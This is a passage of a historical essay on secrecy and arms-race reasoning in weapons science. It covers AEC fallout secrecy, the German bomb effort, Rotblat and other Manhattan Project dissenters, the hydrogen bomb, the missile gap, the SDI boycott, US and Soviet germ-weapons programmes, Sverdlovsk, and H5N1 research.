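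In early February 1955 the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had no access to the AEC's data, estimated that fallout could endanger about 10,000 square miles, as a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported. About a week later, on 15 February, the AEC published a figure close to his. In *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1955), Strauss and the AEC said that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles, roughly the land area of New Jersey, so heavily that survival might have depended on leaving or taking shelter. Nearly everyone who stayed in the open along a belt 140 miles long would have been in mortal danger.

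The report also included safety information that the delay had kept from the public. An ordinary basement would cut the radiation to about a tenth, and a cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to about one five-thousandth. Families could use this information without learning anything about how to build a bomb.

It is unclear how much Lapp hastened the release, since the AEC's statement had been waiting since December and Peterson was also pressing for it. But once Lapp, a physicist working from public information, had published a larger fallout area than the official one, secrecy no longer reassured people.

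### Secrets with a military purpose

Fallout can reveal how a bomb works, so the AEC had a real reason to keep some facts secret. After the first full-scale American hydrogen explosion in 1952, the weather kept the remains of the cloud over the Pacific for seven days. Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, explain that this made it hard for the Soviet Union to collect samples and learn what had exploded. The composition of Bravo's ash was sensitive for the same reason. The size of the area where people should go indoors was much less sensitive, and the AEC eventually published it without revealing the design.

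ACHRE accepted that national security could justify secrecy, even about a deliberate release of radiation. It also credited the AEC with reform. From about 1950 officials very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people, and by 1955 less than 5 per cent of the AEC's medical programme was secret. A 1951 executive order limited classification to matters of national security. These changes came during the Korean War and the race for the hydrogen bomb, which is evidence against the idea that concealment simply rises with the sense of emergency.

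Officials could also hide information without classifying it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that they used a cover story when collecting the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited possible bad publicity as a reason for withholding details of the plutonium injections.

### Who paid for the silence

Hiding the dangers denied exposed people the chance to protect themselves, refuse exposure, or seek treatment and compensation while it could still help. Victims of the Bravo test in the Marshall Islands received nothing from the US government until the mid-1960s. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports that 30 of 3,709 Marshallese born before the test had thyroid cancer when examined in the 1990s. That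 count alone cannot show how many of the cancers came from fallout.

Secrecy also kept the AEC from getting help from people who might have corrected its mistakes. At Hanford, its scientists had overlooked milk as a route of exposure. In the Pacific, its public assurances did not account for how plankton and fish concentrated radioactive material, which Japanese scientists discovered on a 51-day voyage. Nobody can say whether outside biologists would have spotted the danger in milk sooner, but they had no measurements to work from.

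Distrust then made the AEC's work harder. The *Lucky Dragon*'s crew did not give American doctors full access because, according to the Japanese government, they feared being treated as experimental material. In a May 1954 telegram published by the State Department, the US embassy in Tokyo blamed the breakdown in cooperation on a "small group" of Japanese scientists.

Hiding the dangers damaged public trust for decades. Goodman thinks that misleading reassurances about nuclear tests helped make Americans unwilling to accept even very small risks. In 1993 congressional investigators counted thirteen secret releases of radiation, and the agencies found far more when they searched their files again. Witnesses told ACHRE that the government had kept its secrets from the American public, not from the enemy. By then people were unlikely to believe even an honest assurance that a dose had been harmless,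 as most doses from the Green Run probably were.

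## What happened when the rival turned out not to be racing?

Officials hid radiation hazards from the public, but the scientists on the bomb project also lacked information, above all about the enemy. Most of them had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence knew Germany would not. Anyone who had accepted the bomb's dangers only to beat Hitler then had reason to reconsider.

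### What German physicists had tried by 1942

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. In April 1939 the German government gathered a group of scientists, later known as the Uranium Club, to study possible uses of fission, and the army took the group over when the war began. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares the club's work with the Manhattan Project's.

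The club worked mainly towards a reactor. In the spring of 1942 Werner Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a small pile in Leipzig that multiplied neutrons, slightly before Fermi's group in the United States reached the same stage. The Leipzig pile held about 570 kilograms of uranium, while Fermi's first self-sustaining reactor, which started up that December, held more than 40,000 kilograms of uranium and its oxide. German chemists also tried to enrich uranium, or raise its share of the rare form that can explode. They gave up one method in autumn 1941, and their centrifuges never got beyond experiments.

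The German scientists had done almost nothing on the bomb itself. An American paper of June 1940 had shown physicists everywhere that a reactor would produce a new, long-lived element, later called plutonium, which might serve as an explosive. A German army report of February 1942 praised this prospect in its introduction and conclusion but cited no work on it and included no study of how a bomb would function. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had written such a study in a few days in 1940, and it started the British project.

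By then the German leadership had little reason to start a bomb programme. In December 1941 the army received orders to stop research that would not produce results during the war, and it gave up the uranium project. In June 1942 Albert Speer concluded that pursuing an atomic bomb was futile and turned to the V-2 rocket. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, while the entire uranium project cost about 10 million. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed.

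The physicists' motives are harder to establish. Ten German scientists were at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones, when they heard about Hiroshima. According to Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed that they had failed because, "on principle", they had not wanted to succeed. Erich Bagge privately called this absurd. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Walker argues that the physicists did as much as their materials allowed. Popp and colleagues dispute this, but neither account supports the idea that German scientists examined the dangers of a bomb and refused to build one.

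### What the Allies knew, and when

In the early years of the war, nobody on the Allied side could be sure that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Reflecting on the Bomb*, Leona Woods Marshall, who worked on Fermi's reactor, recalled that "everyone was terrified" that the Germans were ahead. Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, describes turning down an invitation to join the work, going back to his thesis for about three minutes, and then pacing the floor at the thought of Hitler with a bomb. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies had only fragments of intelligence and did not know until shortly before the German surrender that there was no threat.

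That date is too late, because reassuring evidence arrived earlier. Peierls followed the German journals during the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. Klaus Fuchs, later exposed as a Soviet spy, helped with these surveys and was not alarmed either. Some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in Germany during the war, many by people whom any bomb project would have needed. In March 1944 Oppenheimer told a security officer that a new German paper, taken at face value, showed ignorance of a point decisive to the project, though he warned that the ignorance might be feigned.

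Firm proof came in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. Samuel Goudsmit was chief scientist of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to investigate German atomic research. At Strasbourg he seized papers that included correspondence with Heisenberg. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes his later judgement that they were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapon and lagged far behind even in reactor research.

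The rival's chance of winning, *w* in the break-even formula, was therefore unknown in 1940, doubtful by early 1944 and close to zero by Christmas 1944. By then the German threat could justify almost no risk. The remaining risk was large, as Niels Bohr and others at Los Alamos already expected a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union that could endanger whole nations.

### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

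Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had worked on the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day in the war against Germany. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave.

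Rotblat says in a 1985 essay, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum (*Rotblat Account*), that the security chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved it, because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

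Rotblat drew on earlier and later conversations to explain why others stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity, since people wanted to see whether their calculations were right before debating what to do with the bomb. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. That last judgement is his impression, and he admitted he could not promise to act differently in a similar situation.

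Robert Wilson, who headed the research division, did raise the question. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he remembered putting up notices in early 1945 for a meeting on the impact of the "gadget", as the bomb was known. Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security staff, then came and dominated the discussion. About twenty people asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer argued that the founders of the United Nations, who were to meet in San Francisco in April, ought to know that such a weapon was possible, and the group agreed and went back to work.

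This reason for finishing the bomb soon expired, too. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the Trinity test, and the laboratory did not reconsider. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity*, a documentary about Oppenheimer, Wilson said that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany surrendered. Leaving "simply was not in the air", he said, and he did not know of anybody who had done it. It probably mattered that Rotblat had been ordered to keep quiet about why he left, because colleagues who thought he was worried about his wife could not take him as an example.

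Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, recalled in the same film that nobody slowed down after the German surrender. He denied that they kept working because they understood the bomb's importance against Japan, and said that "the machinery had caught us in its trap". The computer scientist Danny Hillis, in Web of Stories' *The Manhattan Project and its influence on scientists*, reports a similar explanation from Feynman, who told him that the physicists were so absorbed in the technical work that they barely noticed the original reason for it had gone. Feynman told the BBC in 1981 that he had been wrong not to reconsider, and added, "I simply didn't think."

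Those who stayed had one substantial argument for continuing. Soldiers were dying in the war with Japan, and a weapon that ended the fighting would save many of them. But Japan had no serious bomb project, so the reason for building the bomb was now to end the war sooner rather than to beat a rival. That change called for a new decision, and by most of these accounts few people made one. Walzer's rule against overriding people's rights merely to win sooner would have ruled out this justification anyway.

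Officials had dropped Germany as a target long before the scientists knew. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project favoured a Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. In IEER's *Always the Target*, Glenn Seaborg, who had led the discovery of plutonium, said he had believed until the German surrender that Germany would be the target. The physicists sincerely believed the race narrative that had recruited them, but the people who controlled the bomb were already planning for a different target.

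### The Chicago scientists try to reopen the question

The Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work by 1945, and its staff had time to think about the consequences. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how many scientists went from fearing a German bomb to fearing a postwar arms race. In June a committee chaired by James Franck, a German Nobel laureate who had left when Hitler took power, reported to the War Department that secrecy would preserve the American lead for a few years at most. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and lose the United States the trust it needed to negotiate controls. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead.

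Five days later, a panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Seaborg, who served on Franck's committee, did not conclude that the project had been a mistake. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that young critics had not lived through the time when the physicists thought they were losing to Hitler.

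In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start atomic research in 1939, circulated a petition to President Truman. Its final version asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at Chicago signed it. The Nuclear Museum counts 155 signatures, including those from Oak Ridge, and says the petition never reached Truman. Szilard also sent it to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation there.

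The army also wanted to know what the Chicago scientists thought. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, polled them on 12 July at Compton's request, and 150 voted.

| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
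| Give a demonstration in America before Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have read this result in opposite ways. Compton later said that 87 per cent had accepted military use, at least if other means failed, which is the sum of the first three rows. But 85 per cent rejected the first option, which comes closest to what the government did. Much depends on how voters understood a "military demonstration in Japan", which could have meant an attack on a naval base or on a city.

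No one involved in these efforts asked whether to finish the bomb. Seven months after Strasbourg, even the project's most determined critics were arguing about how to use it.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, pressed for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all advised against the programme. The ninth, Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he would need good arguments to oppose it.

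The committee thought an all-out effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It opposed the effort because the weapon's power had no limit, so using it would kill civilians on a vast scale. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested asking other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

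The six also responded to the argument that the United States was in a race. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from developing the weapon, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its atomic bombs. In the formula's terms, the committee conceded that *w* might be high but thought *q* was small, because the hydrogen bomb would add little to the protection the country already had.

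Truman's advisers emphasised the rival. Strauss told the president that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior officials for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the officials said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He treated the rival's ability to build it as sufficient reason to proceed, without addressing the committee's question of what the bomb would add.

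This time the rival was working on the weapon. Soviet physicists had begun studying hydrogen bombs before Truman's announcement. They tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first full-scale American explosion, and a true two-stage weapon in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the 1953 bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, accepted in *The Advisors* (1976) that the Soviets would have gone ahead, but argued that the United States, with its large stock of atomic bombs, could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up before the gap mattered. His argument is about *q*, which Truman never asked about, and relies on hindsight about how quickly both sides could have built the weapon.

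Bethe changed his mind twice. In October 1949 Teller asked him to come back to Los Alamos, but he refused after talking with a friend, the physicist Victor Weisskopf, about what the world would look like after a war with hydrogen bombs. In 1950 he wrote an article against the bomb for *Scientific American*, and the AEC had the printers burn 3,000 copies because it thought some passages revealed secrets. He joined the work after North Korea invaded the South that June. At first he hoped to prove that the bomb was impossible, and he reasoned that others would build it without him. But if his absence would make no difference, his help would not protect the country. In 1954 he testified that he still felt he had "done the wrong thing".

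Bethe's return is a better example of an emergency raising a scientist's tolerance for risk than anything at Los Alamos in 1945. The Korean War didn't make the hydrogen bomb safer or show that the Soviets were closer to building one, but it changed Bethe's view of the danger they posed.

Oppenheimer gave a different explanation for his own change of view. At the 1954 hearing that removed his security clearance, he said that the 1949 hydrogen bomb design had been "a tortured thing", but that the one Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951 was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it. When physicists see such a thing, he said, "you go ahead and do it" and argue about its use only after it has succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He was defending himself before a hostile board and may have preferred a technical reason to a moral one. But the timing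 supports him, because the committee's resistance faded in 1951 when the new design appeared. Technical curiosity can drive weapons work without a rival, though in this case there was one.

### The missile gap

Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1958, when secret intelligence estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred intercontinental missiles, and thousands in the 1960s. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks, and he recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* that he and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

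In 1961 new intelligence, much of it from satellites, showed that this "missile gap" did not exist, although Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. By Ellsberg's account the Soviets had four such missiles at a single site, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate of that September gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, higher than his figure but still a small fraction of the forecast. Ellsberg reasoned that because the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the time available, they had chosen not to seek the ability to strike first. He concluded that the theory behind years of RAND's work was wrong.

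Fear of a missile gap was part of the alarm after Sputnik, and it had already affected safety. Sandia's engineers, hurrying to build a missile warhead, at first left out a safety switch. They took that risk to close a gap in missile numbers that did not exist. The United States did not slow its missile building when this became known, and the Kennedy administration went on to plan a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

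### Belfield's argument and the reply to it

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risk, compared the cases of Szilard and Ellsberg in a 2022 essay warning about AI. Both men feared nuclear weapons but joined urgent efforts to build them because they believed a totalitarian enemy was about to get ahead. In each case the enemy had decided against a comparable effort. Belfield therefore thinks their work mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, perhaps by a decade for the atomic bomb and five years for the missiles. He also cites the Soviet germ weapons programme, which grew partly out of false beliefs about American plans. He concludes that scientists should check whether a rival is racing, distrust secrecy that prevents them from checking, and remember that governments can't run such projects without them.

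Belfield grants that the atomic scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, and this is his critics' strongest point. In 1940 nobody in Britain or America could see inside the German project. Germany had discovered fission and had excellent physicists, and Popp and colleagues think a few German plutonium bombs were just possible if a determined programme had begun by that summer. Even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb justified a great deal of effort to prevent it. The United States has also underestimated a rival, as many officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came. Anyone who assumed that every race was imaginary would have been wrong about the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs.

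The reply is convincing about the decision to join but much less so about the decision to stay, which Belfield's essay treats more briefly. Pablo, who commented on the essay, added a second danger, that people heavily invested in such a project become much less likely to abandon it when the evidence changes. Belfield agreed, and pointed out that the United States had not slowed its missile programme after 1960 either. Pablo is wrong that everyone at Los Alamos had Rotblat's information, because Wilson remembered learning the truth about the German project only at the end of the war. But anyone there could see from the newspapers in early 1945 that Germany would lose before the bomb was ready, and Wilson's meeting shows that some did.

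The Soviet example is also a weaker defence of the earlier race than it looks. Walker finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union making such a great effort without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, the American project helped create the rival that later justified the hydrogen bomb, and *q* was negative over the longer run. Yet the Soviets had begun a small atomic project during the war, and Stalin would probably have wanted the weapon eventually. Belfield's ten-year figure is a guess about what would have happened if nobody had hurried, and no document can confirm it.

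### Refusing Star Wars money

Four decades after Rotblat left alone, unable to say why, thousands of scientists publicly refused military work together. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. The pledge called the programme "ill-conceived and dangerous" and said that no defence could reliably protect the population against a Soviet attack.

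By May 1986 about 3,700 professors and senior researchers had signed, along with about 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers. The signers included more than half of the faculty in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

The boycott hurt SDI politically but did not leave it short of researchers. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and military contractors, only a few per cent went to universities, and the SDI office still received far more proposals than it could fund. James Ionson, who ran the office's science programme, had said that being able to name a researcher at MIT gave him something real to sell to Congress. The pledge gave Congress a list of prominent researchers who said the idea would not work. For 1987 Congress voted about a third less than Reagan had requested, though worries about the budget deficit and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences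 also contributed to the cut.

University scientists could refuse SDI funding without giving up much. Many had tenure, and other agencies would pay for their research. Some who signed the pledge worked in fields that SDI would never have funded, so they lost nothing. They needed no security clearance and could state their reasons openly. The country was not at war, and many of them thought the system technically hopeless, so for them *q* was near zero even if the Soviet threat was real. A physicist who believed that SDI would work and that the Soviets were building the same thing would have found the pledge much harder to sign.

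Dissent did more harm to scientists whose careers were in a weapons laboratory than to those with university posts. Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons work at Livermore, objected when Teller told senior officials that an X-ray laser for SDI was much further advanced than it was. The laboratory's director would not let him send corrections. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 but stayed at the laboratory, which moved him to a windowless office. Colleagues named it Gorky West, after the city to which the Soviet government had exiled Sakharov. The computer scientist David Parnas thought nobody could write trustworthy software for SDI, and in June 1985 he resigned from an advisory panel on the system that paid 1,000 dollars a day. He went on working as a professor. Rotblat had also had a university post to return to, in Liverpool.

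## Did biodefence make dangerous germ research easier to justify?

American physicists had feared a German atomic bomb that nobody was building, but American biologists, who feared German and Japanese germ weapons, were right about Japan. Hitler had forbidden offensive work with germs, and German scientists did little of it. But a Japanese army unit in occupied China, led by the physician Shiro Ishii, infected prisoners and civilians with plague, anthrax and other diseases. *This is (Not) a Test*, Balcom's history of the American programme, cites an estimate of 10,000 people murdered.

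Biodefence, or research on protecting people from germ weapons, overlaps with research on attack because anyone testing a vaccine or an alarm has to know what an attack would be like. In 1941 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked a committee of nine scientists to look into germ warfare. The National Research Council's *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997) reprints part of their secret answer. The committee assumed that a nation at war would use any method that seemed to help it, so the "one logical course" was to study germ warfare from every angle and prepare against it. This race narrative did not depend on what any particular enemy was doing, so no intelligence report could have refuted it. Roosevelt approved a programme in May 1942 and put it inside a civilian welfare agency to avoid alarming the public. The Army soon built its main laboratory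 at Camp Detrick in Maryland.

The programme continued after both enemies were defeated. In 1947 Detrick's investigators went to Japan to question Ishii's staff. They wrote that American laboratories could not have obtained such data "because of the scruples attached to human experimentation." The United States gave Ishii and his team immunity from prosecution in exchange for the data and kept the bargain secret for decades. The American scientists were willing to use the results of experiments they would not do themselves. Also in 1947, as the Cold War began, the budget of the service that ran germ weapons research returned to its wartime level, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

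### Germs over American cities

In 1948 Ira Baldwin, a bacteriologist who had been Detrick's scientific director, warned that foreign agents were probably already in the country and could spread disease. He recommended secretly testing subways, ventilation systems and water supplies with "innocuous organisms". By the National Research Council's count, the Army ran 160 tests at 66 places in the United States and Canada over the next two decades, using bacteria and powders in place of real weapons. Balcom counts more than 200.

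From 20 to 27 September 1950, a Navy ship off San Francisco released two kinds of bacteria that most bacteriologists then considered harmless. Monitors at 43 sites showed that nearly all of the city's 800,000 residents could have inhaled some. Soon afterwards, eleven patients at Stanford's hospital in the city developed infections with one of them, *Serratia marcescens*. Such infections were so rare that the doctors published a paper on them. One patient, Edward Nevin, a 75-year-old retired pipefitter recovering from surgery, died. The test became public only in 1976, as Smithsonian Magazine notes.

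The timing is the main evidence that the test killed him. But all eleven patients had undergone medical procedures at the same hospital, and no other hospital reported a cluster, which is odd if the whole city had breathed in the bacteria. The U.S. Senate's *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977* (1977) records a hearing at which George Connell, of the Center for Disease Control, said doctors generally detect infections with this organism in hospital patients with catheters. He nevertheless said he would never expose anyone to it if he had the choice. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told the same hearing that the tests had been unnecessary and had taught the military very little. The Army admitted it had never monitored the health of people in the test areas, so nobody can now determine whether the bacteria harmed them.

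Nevin's family sued and lost, without a ruling on what killed him. In *Mabel Nevin v. United States* (1983), the Ninth Circuit held that General Anthony McAuliffe, who approved the test, had weighed national security and secrecy against the risks, and that a court was not equipped to weigh them again. Because the decision called for an emergency judgement, it was beyond legal review. The ruling also shows that McAuliffe would not approve every test, since he rejected a plan to release the same bacterium in the New York subway. The Army did run a test there in 1966, with a different organism.

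These tests also had an offensive purpose. The Army released a fluorescent powder over Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg, which resembled Soviet cities in climate, terrain and size, to work out how much germ agent it would need to attack places like Moscow and Leningrad. The National Research Council judged that the powder had not harmed residents. But the Army had told city officials that it was studying smoke screens, so even those who might have agreed to defensive tests had no chance to refuse to help plan an attack.

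### Nixon gives the weapons up

On 25 November 1969, while American troops were fighting in Vietnam, President Nixon renounced germ weapons. The Army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, which implied that germ weapons did little to deter an enemy. Meselson, who had lobbied Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, also argued that germ weapons were cheap, so an American programme would show poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction and might create new enemies.

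Nixon gave up biological weapons during the Vietnam War and the Cold War, though the case for keeping them had always been weaker than the case for nuclear weapons. The decision also removed the main reason for secrecy. Meselson told the Senate that a presidential advisory panel had reviewed American biological defence work in 1970 and found almost nothing that needed to be classified. He thought openness was the best protection against misuse.

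### The Soviet programme

In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Within two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

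Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992, described in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) how a security officer briefed him as a young recruit. The officer told him that a treaty banned the work, and that the Americans had also signed it but were lying. Alibek replied that he thought so too. He and his colleagues believed Nixon's announcement had only hidden the American programme better.

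Historians treat some of Alibek's other claims with caution, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), found that other veterans also remembered believing the Americans were cheating. The book also draws on papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, which show that senior officials knew they were breaking the treaty and discussed how to hide it. Those officials may still have thought the Americans were cheating, but they could not have had evidence of it, because the United States no longer had an offensive programme.

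Another motive was money for science. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the Soviet leadership in the early 1970s that genetic engineering had military uses and that the country was falling behind. Soviet biology was recovering from decades of official hostility to genetics, and military funding paid for modern laboratories. Some of the programme's promoters wanted it regardless of the American threat, but the threat helped them argue for it.

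Americans may also have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American germ programme had survived Nixon's order. This deception may have helped to start a race with a programme that did not exist. Leitenberg and Zilinskas examine the story at length, but nobody has shown that it changed a Soviet decision.

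Alibek stopped believing that the United States had a biological weapons programme after he visited American sites on an official inspection in December 1991 and found none. He wrote that his superiors then wanted a report saying the opposite, and he resigned. At Los Alamos, only Rotblat had left after similar news that Germany was not building an atomic bomb.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Anthrax does not spread between people, so the danger was limited to the city and the villages downwind.

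The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while a later count quoted in *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article put them at as many as a thousand. No one can check the higher figures, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, took or destroyed most of the hospital records.

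Meselson, whom the CIA consulted about the outbreak, at first thought the meat story was plausible. His team got into the city in 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and autopsy notes from the KGB. The damage was in the victims' chests, which meant they had inhaled the spores. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, interviewed families to find out where each victim had been in early April.

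The researchers mapped the results and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Tainted meat would not have sickened people in a straight line downwind. The team published the results in *Science* in 1994.

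The cover story probably caused avoidable deaths, because some people fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak, and antibiotics taken in time can prevent the disease. Health workers did treat victims' households and vaccinate much of the district, but a warning about meat gave no special protection to people who had been downwind on the day of the leak. The programme continued after the accident. According to Alibek, the military moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where he led the work on a more potent weapon.

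### After the anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002.

Much of the money went to laboratories. GAO reported in 2009 that the number of registered high-containment laboratories, which handle germs that can cause serious or fatal disease, had grown from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Some of that increase may reflect better registration. GAO also found that no federal agency was responsible for judging the total risk from these laboratories. Even if each new laboratory met its own safety standard, the chance of an accident somewhere could keep rising as more were added. Carl Walske had seen the same problem in the nuclear stockpile.

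In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators thought he had wanted to rescue a struggling vaccine programme. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence fitted the FBI's account but could not prove it. If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that made biodefence a national priority.

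The emergency also led to some stricter rules. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 made it a crime to hold dangerous germs without a legitimate purpose, and required every laboratory keeping listed germs to register and its staff to undergo FBI checks. These laws addressed theft and terrorism much more than accidents.

In June 2014 the CDC discovered that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. Weeks later it disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus. Workers on the Maryland campus of the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. In 2015 the Army learned that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. None of these mistakes is known to have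 made anyone ill, but all happened at institutions the government considered among its most careful.

### A flu virus made more transmissible

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people. Of about 600 cases confirmed by 2012, nearly 60 per cent had been fatal, though that figure leaves out mild cases that doctors missed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had paid for the work. A pandemic started by such a virus would be a catastrophe for humanity, far worse than anything a leak from Sverdlovsk could have caused.

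In December 2011, three senior NIH officials, Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins, defended the experiments in a *Washington Post* article titled "A flu virus risk worth taking". They argued that nature might produce such a virus at any time, and that scientists who knew the warning signs could watch for it in birds and prepare vaccines. This was emergency framing with nature, rather than an enemy, as the threat. It resembled the wartime committee's argument in 1942 for studying an ever-possible threat before it arrived.

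Critics replied that laboratory results did not reliably predict which wild viruses would become dangerous, and that safer research could supply most of what vaccine makers needed. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped the work for a year from January 2012. During the pause, the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in full.

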